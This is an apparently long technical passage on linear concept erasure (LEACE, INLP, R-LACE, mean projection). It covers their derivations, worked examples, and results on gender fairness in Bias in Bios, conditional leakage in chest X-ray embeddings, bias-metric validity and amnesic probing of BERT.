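With two groups, we first subtract the overall mean μ from every vector so that the average is zero. Let S be the covariance matrix of the vectors, and let c be the covariance between the vectors and the label, which points along the difference between the group means. We write the edit as Px = x − Dx, where Dx is the part to subtract. We want to minimise the average of ‖Dx‖² over all the vectors, subject to the condition Pc = 0, which is the same as Dc = c.

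The problem then splits into one small problem for each row of D. The ith row, dᵢ, determines the change to the ith entry of the vector and nothing else, and the task is to

minimise dᵢᵀSdᵢ subject to dᵢ·c = cᵢ

At the minimum, the gradient of the cost, 2Sdᵢ, must be a multiple of c. Otherwise a small change to dᵢ could lower the cost without breaking the condition. So dᵢ is a multiple of S⁻¹c. This vector is θ, the weights of the linear regression that best predicts the label, which INLP with a least-squares classifier would project out. The condition fixes the multiple at cᵢ/(θ·c). Stacking the rows and putting the mean back gives

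r(x) = x − [θ·(x − μ) / (θ·c)] c

Here the regression score θ·(x − μ) determines how far a vector moves, and c determines the direction. INLP uses θ for both, which generally leaves part of the mean difference in place. Mean projection erases the concept by using c for both, but it generally moves the vectors further than necessary.

Suppose each vector has two entries and women and men are equally common. Each group follows a normal distribution, with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the covariance matrix of the whole population is

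S = [2 1; 1 2]

With labels of 1 and −1, c is (1, 0) and θ is (2/3, −1/3), so the formula maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂). It replaces the first entry, the only one whose average differs between the groups, with half the second. The mean squared change is the average of (x₁ − x₂/2)², which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

The formula leaves the overall mean unchanged, so it doesn't shift all the vectors needlessly. If the group means were (11, 0) and (9, 0), the mean squared distance the vectors move would still be 1.5. Setting the first entry to zero would make it 102, because every vector would move by about 10.

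### One solution for every norm

The best edit doesn't depend on how much weight each entry gets in the squared distance. Ordinary squared distance weights all entries equally, but whatever uses the vectors afterwards may depend on some entries much more than on others. Counting changes to the second entry ten times as much would give the same edit, because no condition links the rows of D, so each row has the same best value whatever its entry's weight.

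A more general norm, ‖v‖² = vᵀMv for a suitable matrix M, also assigns weights to combinations of entries. Rotating the axes until M is diagonal brings back the previous case. The Mahalanobis norm, for example, measures a change relative to how much the vectors normally vary in that direction. A user therefore doesn't have to know in advance which directions matter.

*LEACE* adds that any such norm can locally approximate other measures of difference, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between probability distributions. However, the theorem requires the same M for all vectors. A deep network may be sensitive to different directions for different inputs, in which case the edit may not be the least disruptive one.

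### Whiten, project, unwhiten, subtract

With more than two classes, the cross-covariance matrix Σ takes the place of c, and the formula becomes

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

The matrix W is the inverse square root of S. Multiplying by it "whitens" the vectors, which means that their entries become uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ, the directions in which the whitened vectors vary with the labels. W⁺ reverses the whitening. (The plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, which also works when the vectors don't vary at all in some directions. LEACE leaves those directions alone.)

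In the example, the formula takes the point (3, 1) through four steps:

1. Whiten it, which gives about (2.15, 0.15).
2. Project the result onto the whitened mean difference, which points along (0.79, −0.21). This gives about (1.97, −0.53).
3. Unwhiten that, which gives (2.5, 0).
4. Subtract it from the original point, which leaves (0.5, 1).

Whitening makes the problem easy because it makes θ and c parallel. An orthogonal projection is then the best edit, and INLP with a least-squares classifier, mean projection and LEACE all make the same edit. *MidSteer* (2026) proves a related result for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its internal vectors. On data with zero mean and identity covariance, its procedure for deleting a concept is the same as LEACE.

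### Why the best projection is oblique

INLP, R-LACE and SAL all use orthogonal projections, which move each point to the nearest point in a given subspace. But the condition PΣ = 0 specifies only which directions the edit must map to zero, and leaves open which subspace the points end up in.

In the example, both mean projection and LEACE move every point horizontally. Mean projection moves it to the vertical line where x₁ is zero. LEACE moves it to the slanted line where x₁ = x₂/2, which is closer on average because the two entries are correlated. The best linear guess at x₁ from x₂ is x₂/2. Mean projection replaces x₁ with zero instead, so its edit is larger on average (2 compared with 1.5).

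The slant doesn't preserve any extra information, because (x₂/2, x₂) and (0, x₂) both depend only on x₂. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* compares two such erasers and notes that when projections flatten the same directions, linear models retrained on their outputs without a penalty on large weights make identical predictions. The smaller edit is useful when the model that receives the vectors is already trained and won't be retrained.

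Oblique projections can make a vector longer, which orthogonal ones never do. For example, LEACE moves (0, 1) to (0.5, 1). In early experiments that erased a concept at every layer of a language model, the vectors at some layers grew until the computation failed, but SAL never caused this. To prevent it, *LEACE* checks whether the edit increases the vectors' total variance and, if so, uses a weighted average of the oblique and orthogonal projections. The average still satisfies PΣ = 0, and the mean squared distance it moves the vectors is no greater than with the orthogonal projection alone.

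In exact arithmetic, that check should never find an increase in variance, because each edited entry is what remains of the original after a regression. *LEACE* reports that the remedy worked in practice, which suggests that numerical error contributed to the failures.

### The methods compared on one example

The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the two normally distributed groups after each method has edited them. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

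| Edit | Where (x₁, x₂) goes | Mean squared change | Gender accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x₁, x₂) | 0 | 92% |
| INLP, one round | ((x₁ + 2x₂)/5, 2(x₁ + 2x₂)/5) | 1.2 | 61% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 4 | 50% |
| Mean projection | (0, x₂) | 2 | 50% |
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | 1.5 | 50% |
| Oracle LEACE (needs the label) | (x₁ − 1, x₂) for women, (x₁ + 1, x₂) for men | 1 | 50% |

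INLP's first round removes the direction (2, −1). This changes the vectors less than LEACE does, but the group means still differ along (1, 2). INLP therefore needs a second round, which deletes everything that is left, as in the earlier example with two independent numbers.

Full-rank SAL gives the same result as mean projection here, as does R-LACE if it removes one dimension and its search succeeds, because the only orthogonal projection that erases the concept by removing one dimension is the one that removes c. Nonlinear classifiers also can't do better than guessing after mean projection or LEACE, because the groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix.

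### When the label is known

LEACE needs labels only for fitting. Afterwards, it edits new vectors without knowing which group they belong to. If the label of every vector is available, a smaller edit is possible, and *LEACE* derives it under the name oracle LEACE:

x′ = x − ΣV⁺(z − E[Z])

Here z is the label of this vector and V is the covariance matrix of the labels. The part after the minus sign comes from an ordinary least-squares regression that predicts the vector from the label, the reverse of the usual direction. Subtracting it leaves the residual plus a constant that keeps the overall mean in place. The residual is uncorrelated with the label by construction.

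When the labels are groups, the best prediction for a vector is the mean of its group. Oracle LEACE therefore subtracts the group's mean and adds the overall mean. *Oracle LEACE*, a blog post from EleutherAI, the research group of *LEACE*'s first author, works this out for two groups. If 70% of the people are men, each man's vector moves by 0.3 times the mean difference, and each woman's moves by 0.7 times that in the opposite direction. In the example with equal groups, every vector moves by 1.

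For two groups, the mean squared change LEACE makes to the vectors equals that of oracle LEACE divided by R², the share of the label's variance that a linear regression on the vectors explains. In the example, R² is 2/3, so the change is 1.5 times as large as the oracle's. LEACE has to estimate the label from the vector, and the worse the estimate, the larger the change relative to the oracle's.

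*LEACE* gives an example where the estimate of the label is perfect. The first entry of the vector is 1 or −1 at random, the label is independently 1 or −1, and the second entry is their sum, so subtracting the first entry from the second recovers the label exactly. LEACE replaces the second entry with the first, for a mean squared change of 1. The oracle would also change the vector by 1, while the best orthogonal projection changes it by 2.

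An edit that depends on the label can add new information about the label to the vectors. Suppose each vector is a single number and two groups, A and B, are equally common. In group A, half the members have the value 0 and half have the value 1, while in group B a quarter have 0 and three quarters have 1. The best classifier is right 62.5% of the time. The means are 0.5 and 0.75, so oracle LEACE adds 0.125 to every member of A and subtracts 0.125 from every member of B. Members of A now have the values 0.125 and 1.125, and members of B have −0.125 and 0.875. The means are now equal, but a nonlinear classifier can identify every member's group because the groups no longer share any values.

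EleutherAI saw this in preliminary experiments, where deep networks trained from scratch on vectors edited by oracle LEACE often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original vectors. It therefore recommends oracle LEACE only for models that are already trained and stay fixed, since these can't learn to exploit the traces. LEACE itself computes the edited vector from the original alone, so it can't add information about the label. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) describes LEACE as reliable for making a feature harder to learn, but reports that all of its quadratic erasers, which also target quadratic classifiers, backfired.

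*Erasing the Wrong Thing* shows another way a label-dependent edit can fail. The paper tested a published method that regresses image vectors on a protected attribute and subtracts the prediction, much as oracle LEACE does. The attribute was whether a chest X-ray shows a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Patients with a collapsed lung are much more likely to have a tube, so the average difference between patients with and without tubes partly reflects the diagnosis. Subtracting the whole difference therefore also shifts patients with a tube relative to patients without one who have the same diagnosis. Across three image models, the edit made it easier for a neural network to detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, raising its AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142 over the unedited vectors.

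### Edits that are not affine

LEACE is the smallest edit only among affine ones. EleutherAI's *Free Form LEACE* finds the smallest edit when r may be any function of the vector, still without access to the label:

r(x) = x − ΣF⁺(f(x) − E[Z])

The function f(x) gives the probability of each class for a vector x, and F is the covariance matrix of these probabilities across the data. The formula replaces the label in oracle LEACE with the best possible guess. In the example with two normally distributed groups, the size of the edit is about 1.3, compared with 1 for oracle LEACE and 1.5 for LEACE.

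The formula requires f, which is unknown in practice. EleutherAI suggests training a neural network to estimate f if there is enough data, and demonstrates the method on a toy problem where f can be calculated exactly. With a poor estimate, the formula no longer guarantees equal means. LEACE avoids this problem because it needs only means and covariances.

### Concepts measured on a scale

The derivation doesn't require the labels to be categories, so the same formula can erase a numerical concept such as a person's age. The guarantee then covers only linear regression with squared error, as in the exact solution of the R-LACE game.

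LEACE may remove far too much when a concept consists of many numbers. In *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) wanted to find out what a medical model learns from raw data that doctors don't already use, such as signs of heart disease that appear in an X-ray of the arteries but not in an outline of the vessels. One approach is to treat the doctors' version of the data as the concept and erase it from the model's vectors.

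Tello Ayala and colleagues show why LEACE fails here, using vectors with four independent entries. The doctors' version contains an exact copy of the first entry and noisy copies of the others, with correlations of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. The cross-covariance matrix Σ is then invertible, so PΣ = 0 only if P is zero. LEACE would therefore delete all four entries, although the last two are only weakly correlated with the doctors' version. The researchers instead remove only the directions whose correlation with the doctors' version exceeds a threshold. A threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 keeps the last two entries intact. The resulting vectors are not linearly guarded, but this application doesn't require them to be.

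### Edit size and accuracy on BERT

*LEACE* compared its method with INLP and R-LACE on frozen BERT's vectors for the online biographies. INLP and R-LACE removed between 1 and 100 dimensions, and LEACE removed one. For each edit, the paper plotted the mean squared change in the vectors against how accurately logistic regression could still predict gender.

Of the three methods, only LEACE brought accuracy down to the level of a constant guess with a small edit. R-LACE came close, and INLP did not. *LEACE* claims that its method is a hundred times faster than R-LACE. This is plausible because the formula needs only one pass through the data to collect the means and covariances, without storing the vectors, and then a few matrix operations.

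The comparison left out mean projection, which makes it less decisive. Mean projection is also a formula, needs no matrix inversion, and by the equal-means theorem guards the vectors just as completely. LEACE's advantage over it is a smaller edit, but these results don't show how much smaller it is on real vectors. Using an oblique projection may shrink the edit only slightly on these BERT vectors, since *LEACE* describes R-LACE's solution as very close to its own even though R-LACE is restricted to orthogonal projections.

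### Estimated means and new data

The formula uses the true means and covariances, but in practice we estimate them from a labelled sample. An error in S affects only the size of the edit, because the formula still removes c completely with any valid covariance matrix in place of S. With the identity matrix, it becomes mean projection. An error in c is more serious, because the edit then removes a slightly wrong direction and leaves part of the true mean difference.

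Estimates of S are unreliable when there are few examples relative to dimensions. Tello Ayala and colleagues, whose method also whitens the vectors, add a constant to the diagonal of each estimated covariance matrix, chosen by a formula that accounts for sample size. In LEACE, the same correction would gradually turn the oblique projection towards the orthogonal one as the constant grows, without affecting erasure on the fitting data. Without a correction, the edit can look better than it is because, with fewer examples than dimensions, a regression can usually fit the labels exactly. R² is then 1 in the sample, and LEACE seems to change the vectors no more than the oracle does.

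*Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives a more exact form of its estimate for the error in c. If the original difference was large, the squared difference that remains in new data after whitening is about

(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p))

where d is the number of dimensions, n is the number of examples used for fitting and p is the share of one group. With 768 dimensions and 10,000 examples split equally, this comes to 0.31, a gap of about 0.55 standard deviations. For normally distributed groups, a classifier that knew the direction of the gap would reach an AUROC of 0.65. With 100,000 examples it would reach 0.55. A real classifier would do worse because it has to estimate the direction from its own data.

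Researchers found a leak of this kind in experiments with photographs of faces. They applied LEACE to vectors from four image models, for 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. Linear classifiers had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, but averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 on photographs of other people, depending on the model.

More examples don't help if the new data come from a different source. LEACE removes one fixed direction for two groups, so it still works if the difference between the means grows or shrinks along that direction, but not if the difference changes direction. Suppose the group means in the running example become (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). The old eraser moves them to (0.25, 0.5) and (−0.25, −0.5), so a linear classifier can again do better than guessing.

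Erasing a concept at several layers of a network causes such a shift by itself, because an edit at one layer changes the vectors at all later layers. Erasers fitted separately on the unedited network may therefore fail when used together. *LEACE* instead fits them in order from the first layer, computing each eraser from the vectors produced by the earlier edits.

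## What erasure does to the fairness of a classifier

Linear guardedness is a property of vectors, but fairness researchers want to know whether a classifier that uses the edited vectors treats men and women alike. Researchers have tested INLP, R-LACE and LEACE on the same collection of online biographies. The classifier became fairer by the usual measure each time, though by very different amounts.

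### The biographies and the TPR gap

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected short biographies from the web for *Bias in Bios* and labelled each with a binary gender and one of 28 professions. The task is to predict the profession from the text. A recruiter might use such a classifier to find candidates, so its mistakes could keep people from getting jobs.

For people of gender g whose true profession is y, the true positive rate TPR(g, y) is the share whom the classifier assigns to y. The gap for one profession is

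GAP(y) = TPR(women, y) − TPR(men, y)

and the usual summary is the root mean square over all 28 professions:

RMS gap = √[(GAP(y₁)² + … + GAP(y₂₈)²) / 28]

Squaring keeps gaps in opposite directions from cancelling. Gaps of 0.2 and −0.2 average zero, but their root mean square is 0.2.

If the gap is zero in every profession, the classifier satisfies equal opportunity. Statistical parity requires the classifier to assign the same share of all women as of all men to each profession. Suppose 6% of the women and 1% of the men in a dataset are nurses, and a classifier makes no mistakes. It recognises every nurse of either gender, so it satisfies equal opportunity, but it labels 6% of women and 1% of men as nurses, which violates statistical parity.

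De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the gaps follow existing imbalances, in that the classifier recognises women more reliably in professions with more women. Such a classifier can make the imbalances worse. If women are 20% of surgeons, and it recognises 60% of the female surgeons and 80% of the male ones, then women are only 16% of the surgeons it identifies.

Deleting names and pronouns from the biographies does not solve the problem, because other words are also associated with gender. For a classifier based on word vectors, the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women was still 0.71 after this deletion. In a similar set-up that kept the names and pronouns, INLP lowered the correlation to 0.425.

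### Three sets of results on BERT

The table shows the main results with frozen BERT. The INLP figures come from Ravfogel et al. (2020), the R-LACE figures from Ravfogel et al. (2022), and the LEACE figures from the *LEACE* paper.

| Eraser | Profession accuracy | RMS gap | Correlation of gap with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, 300 classifiers | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |
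| R-LACE, one dimension | 79.14% → 78.86% | 0.145 → 0.109 | 0.813 → 0.680 |
| LEACE | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 | 0.867 → 0.392 |
| LEACE, profession classifier refitted | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 | not reported |

The final gaps are not comparable across methods, because the gap before erasure ranged from 0.145 to 0.198 and the experiments differed in other details.

LEACE's gap of 0.084 is the smallest in the table, but it presumably belongs to a profession classifier trained on the original vectors and then applied to the edited ones, since *LEACE* contrasts this result with "re-fitting". The procedures for INLP and R-LACE retrain the last layer after the edit, so the 0.158 in the last row is the fairer figure to compare with theirs. On that basis, LEACE reduced the gap by 20%, R-LACE by 25% and INLP by 48%, but INLP also lost almost six percentage points of accuracy.

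INLP can reduce the gap without lowering accuracy. With bag-of-words vectors, which record how often each word occurs, profession accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1% while the gap fell from 0.203 to 0.124. With FastText word vectors, however, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 73.0% and the gap from 0.184 to 0.089. Each entry of a bag-of-words vector stands for one word, so Ravfogel and colleagues could also rank words by how much INLP had changed their weights. "Ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" ranked highest, although some lower-ranked words had no obvious connection with gender.

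### The gap can stay when gender has gone

In the 2022 experiments with fine-tuned BERT, the link between erasure and fairness almost vanishes.

| Fine-tuned BERT | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 96.89% | 85.12% | 0.123 |
| R-LACE, one dimension | 54.59% | 85.09% | 0.117 |
| INLP, 100 dimensions | 53.04% | 84.98% | 0.113 |
| Linear adversary during fine-tuning | 99.23% | 84.92% | 0.124 |
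| Nonlinear adversary during fine-tuning | 99.57% | 84.87% | 0.128 |

R-LACE made gender almost unreadable to a linear classifier, but the true positive rate (TPR) gap fell by 0.006, less than its standard deviation across five runs (0.011). Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the connection between recovering gender and the TPR gap "is not clear cut".

The two LEACE results show that guardedness alone can't determine the gap. Both profession classifiers are linear and take the same guarded vectors as input, so each gives men and women the same average score for every profession, at least on the data used to fit the eraser. Yet one classifier's gap is nearly twice the other's.

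*LEACE* reports the effect of refitting without explaining it. A likely reason is that the old classifier's weights stay fixed after the edit, whereas a new classifier can put more weight on the features that still help predict professions. Some of these features may be more common among male surgeons than among female surgeons, and training does not penalize the classifier for using them.

### Averages over everybody and averages within a profession

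Guardedness equalises average scores over the whole population, while the TPR gap compares people within one profession. Differences within professions can therefore remain if they cancel out overall. Even where the averages within a profession match, the true positive rates may differ, because they depend on how many people score high enough.

A stricter conflict arises whenever a profession is more common in one gender. Let p be the share of women who are nurses and q the share of men. Suppose a linear "nurse" score treats the genders alike, with an average of u for nurses and v for everybody else, whatever their gender. The two overall averages are then

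women: v + p(u − v)
men: v + q(u − v)

and they differ by (p − q)(u − v). Guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If p and q differ, u must equal v, so the score can't separate nurses from others on average. Any linear score that does separate them on guarded vectors must treat men and women differently somewhere, either among the nurses or among the rest.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves this in general for a binary task and a binary attribute, and identifies it as the linear form of a known incompatibility in fair classification. The incompatibility is between statistical parity and the requirement that scores depend on gender only through the true class. That requirement is stricter than equal opportunity because it also covers people outside the profession.

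If the score separates nurses from others equally well for both genders, guardedness raises men's scores relative to women's by (p − q) times that separation. With p = 6% and q = 1%, the shift is a twentieth of the distance between the average nurse's score and the average non-nurse's. Most of the 28 professions contain a small share of the population, so this effect is probably minor in the biographies. It would also favour men in professions dominated by women, whereas the gap that remained after LEACE still tended to favour the majority gender (its correlation with the share of women was 0.392). The remaining gap more likely comes from gender information within professions that lies in directions other than the overall difference between men and women.

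### When race predicts the label

The conflict matters more when the protected attribute and the label are closely linked. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in 2020 with tweets labelled by sentiment and by the writer's race, using the dialect-based race labels from Elazar and Goldberg's experiments. They kept the tweets evenly split by sentiment and by race, but varied how strongly the two were correlated. In the 70% condition, African American English made up 70% of the happy tweets and 30% of the sad ones. The classifier was a small neural network on top of DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emojis. They applied INLP to the network's hidden layer.

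| Share of African American English among happy tweets | Sentiment accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.19 → 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.78 → 0.74 | 0.29 → 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.81 → 0.66 | 0.38 → 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.15 |

INLP changed little when race and sentiment were not associated. In the 80% condition, it removed two thirds of the gap but also lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points, to 0.67. Some of that lost accuracy was not worth keeping, because a classifier could be right 80% of the time by guessing sentiment from race alone. But 0.67 is also well below the 0.76 that the network achieved when race did not help predict sentiment, so INLP evidently removed information about sentiment as well.

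### Erasing within each profession

Training each round of INLP on a single profession targets the gender information within that profession, where the TPR gap arises. Ravfogel and colleagues used this remedy in both the tweet and the biography experiments, with sentiment classes instead of professions for the tweets. With 300 rounds and 28 professions, each profession is used about eleven times on average.

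This probably helps explain why INLP reduced the gap more than the erasers that used only the overall difference between genders. But INLP also removed far more dimensions, and the experiments don't separate the two effects. Even so, a gap of 0.095 remained on BERT.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues used a separate mean projection for each occupation, which aims more directly at equal averages within occupations, but this also left a gap in true positive rates on BERT. Equal averages in the training data evidently do not guarantee equal true positive rates on new biographies.

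### Conditional leakage in chest X-rays

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* treats the same mismatch as a privacy problem. A hospital shares image vectors so that others can train a detector for collapsed lungs, but the vectors may also reveal who had a chest tube. The diagnosis alone is evidence of a tube, and the paper calls inference from it imputation. If the vectors reveal more about the tube than the diagnosis does, the paper calls the excess conditional leakage. It counts only conditional leakage as a breach, because anyone allowed to learn the diagnosis can impute the tube anyway.

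The data were 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 88% also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the images without one. Somebody who knew only the diagnosis could rank images by the likelihood of a tube with an AUROC of

½ + ½ × (0.88 − 0.11) ≈ 0.886

which the paper calls the imputation ceiling. After LEACE, the best attack that used only the vectors reached 0.804. An auditor who compared the two numbers might conclude that the vectors gave nothing away beyond the diagnosis.

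The vectors reveal more about whether an image shows a tube than the diagnosis alone does. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker who knew that diagnosis could tell images with a tube from images without one with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.5 if the vectors revealed only the diagnosis. The overall comparison does not show this leak because it consists mostly of pairs of patients with different diagnoses.

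The paper's alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), computes the covariance between the vectors and the tube label separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. It then removes the two resulting directions with a single affine edit. The hospital needs both labels to fit the edit but not to apply it. After the edit, patients with and without a tube have the same average vector within each diagnosis in the fitting data. Their overall averages still differ, as they should if tubes are more common among people with collapsed lungs.

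The table gives AUROCs for vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

| Task | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find collapsed lungs, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Find collapsed lungs, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Find tubes within a diagnosis, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Find tubes within a diagnosis, stronger of two attackers | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

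LEACE lowered the linear lung detector's AUROC by 0.176, about four times as much as TC-LEACE did, and gave almost no additional protection within a diagnosis. As expected from the theory, the loss was mainly in detecting collapsed lungs with a tube. The AUROC for separating these from images showing neither condition fell from about 0.95 to about 0.61, while the AUROC for collapsed lungs without a tube fell only from 0.886 to 0.808. To make the average scores of patients with and without tubes equal, LEACE had to lower the scores of patients with tubes, most of whom had a collapsed lung.

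Some of the remaining leak could come from estimation error, since the attackers worked on images that the eraser had not seen. The paper checked this by fitting the erasers on the same vectors that the hospital would release. After LEACE, logistic regression still detected tubes within the two diagnosis groups, with AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530. After TC-LEACE, the AUROCs were 0.502 and 0.483, close to chance. So part of the leak comes from the choice of what to equalise and would remain even with unlimited data.

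The advantage of TC-LEACE depends on a strong association between the task and the attribute. The paper tested 85 pairs of attributes on photographs of faces, using four image models. TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the corresponding loss in the most strongly associated third of the pairs, but made no useful difference for the others. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so one of the hypotheses the researchers had fixed in advance failed.

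The medical evidence is also narrow, since it covers one task and one attribute, and each test portion had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. The paper measured rankings rather than TPR gaps, so its results don't show that TC-LEACE would make a profession classifier fairer. But they suggest that erasing race or sex from medical vectors across a whole population would suppress real differences in how common a disease is, and that this would harm the patients who fit the pattern.

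### Bias scores of embeddings as a guide to applications

Researchers often judge a debiased embedding by measuring the vectors themselves, for example with the word-association test WEAT, because this requires no application. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2020) tested whether WEAT predicts application bias across several tasks and languages. They measured application bias by equal opportunity and by predictive parity, which requires a positive prediction to be equally reliable for each group. They found positive correlations only in very restricted settings, and in many cases the correlation was negative or absent. They advised against using WEAT to measure a model's bias and recommended building datasets that test the application directly. Similarly, Prost and colleagues found that hard debiasing, which lowers direct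 bias in the embedding, widened the TPR gap.

Later results are more mixed. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five language models on the biographies and compared their bias on that task with several scores computed from the models themselves. A variant of WEAT correlated strongly with bias on the biographies, while CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model prefers stereotypical sentences, correlated less. These correlations are uncertain because they come from only five models.

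The choice of data can also create a correlation. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) revisited an experiment in which a bias score computed from a model's representations correlated strongly with bias in an application. That experiment had used the same dataset for both measurements. When *Choose Your Lenses* computed the score on a different dataset, the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025).

The strongest evidence for such scores comes from *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), which repeated Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' analysis. The only change was to take the words for WEAT from the application's own test data, so that both measurements concerned the same bias. The correlation was then moderate to high for coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to), but there was little or none for hate speech detection.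 Even for coreference, a WEAT score of zero went with a difference of about 0.1 in F1, a common accuracy score, so anyone relying on WEAT alone would underestimate the bias.

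## Erasure as a test of what a language model uses

A probe's accuracy can be misleading because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, just as bias scores computed from vectors can be misleading about an application. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used erasure to test whether BERT uses the information that a probe can read.

### The design of amnesic probing

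BERT learns by predicting words hidden in a sentence. Its final step turns the last-layer vector at each position into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Elazar and colleagues ran INLP on these vectors until a new classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. They then fed the projected vectors to the final step, without retraining it, and counted how often the most probable word was correct.

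A drop in accuracy is weak evidence by itself that a model uses the erased property, because almost any change to the vectors can harm a model that wasn't trained on vectors like them. Elazar and colleagues therefore added two controls. For the random control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. The drop counts as evidence of use only if erasing the property lowers accuracy more than erasing random directions does. For the selectivity control, they attached the true label to each edited vector, as 32 extra numbers, and retrained the final step. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the loss.

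The table gives their results for text in which no word is hidden. BERT's original accuracy was high, about 94%, because the model can see the word it has to predict.

| Property | Dimensions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy (best constant guess) | Word accuracy after INLP | After random removal | After INLP, with labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 738 | 76.00% (11.44%) | 7.05% | 12.31% | 73.78% |
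| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 89.50% (13.22%) | 12.31% | 56.47% | 92.68% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34% (31.76%) | 61.92% | 89.65% | 97.26% |
| Named entity type | 133 | 93.53% (86.09%) | 83.14% | 92.56% | 96.06% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.12% (59.25%) | 94.21% | 93.75% | 96.96% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.09% (58.51%) | 94.32% | 93.86% | 96.93% |

A probe easily finds where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero. With only six properties, the correlation would need to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a model may not use information that a probe can detect.

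Even that result applies only to BERT's final step. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.19%, while random removal lowered it to 57.27%.

The result for syntactic relations is weak because INLP left only 30 of the 768 dimensions, and removing the same number at random did nearly as much damage. The result for coarse part of speech is much clearer. After the erasure, BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words fell from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners, such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. This pattern makes sense because there are few conjunctions, so knowing that the missing word is one is almost enough to identify it. BERT's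 errors included replacing "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and "a" with "final" in another.

### When the probe picks up something else

INLP removes whatever its classifiers use, which may include more than the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even under conditions that favour the classifier. They assumed that some entries of the vector encode the concept, that others encode the main task, and that the concept's entries are enough to predict it perfectly. A support vector machine (SVM) still gives weight to the other entries if they help widen the gap between the groups at the examples closest to the boundary.

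Four people are enough to show the problem. Let the first entry of each vector be positive for surgeons and negative for nurses, and let the second be positive for women and negative for men:

- female surgeon: (1, 1)
- female nurse: (−1, 3)
- male surgeon: (1, −3)
- male nurse: (−1, −1)

The second entry alone gives everybody's gender, with the closest people at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Adding the two entries also gives everybody's gender and widens that distance to about 1.4, so the SVM's weights are (1, 1). INLP then projects out this direction, which sends the female surgeon and the male nurse to (0, 0). An occupation classifier that looked only at the first entry was right about all four people before the projection, but now it can't distinguish these two. Amnesic probing would suggest that the classifier had been using gender.

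The random control is no protection, because the SVM picks out the occupation entry more effectively than a random direction would.

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers they had trained not to use the concept. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so tracking it could not help with the task. In one dataset, the task was to recognise whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP should not have affected these classifiers' accuracy, but whenever the concept was correlated with the task in the data given to INLP, accuracy on contradictions eventually fell to that of random guessing. In two collections of tweets, with the writer's gender and race as the concepts, accuracy fell below 60%.

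Part of this collapse comes from running INLP for many rounds, since every round removes more information. But in an artificial task, stopping early left the classifier dependent on the concept INLP was meant to remove. The classifier had to detect number words, and the concept was the length of the text. By the time its accuracy started to fall, lengthening or shortening a text changed its predicted probability by about 25%, more than before INLP.

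Kumar and colleagues tested only INLP and adversarial training, and conjectured that other methods based on probes would fail similarly. LEACE trains no probe, and in the example with four people it leaves the occupation entry unchanged. The average woman is at (0, 2) and the average man at (0, −2), so LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, −x₁). Mean projection maps it to (x₁, 0), which also preserves the occupation entry. Both methods preserve it only because surgeons are equally common among the women and the men. If more of the men were surgeons, the difference between the averages would have an occupational component, and both methods would remove it. A better eraser therefore avoids errors caused by how an SVM places its boundary, but not errors caused by a real correlation between the concept and the task.

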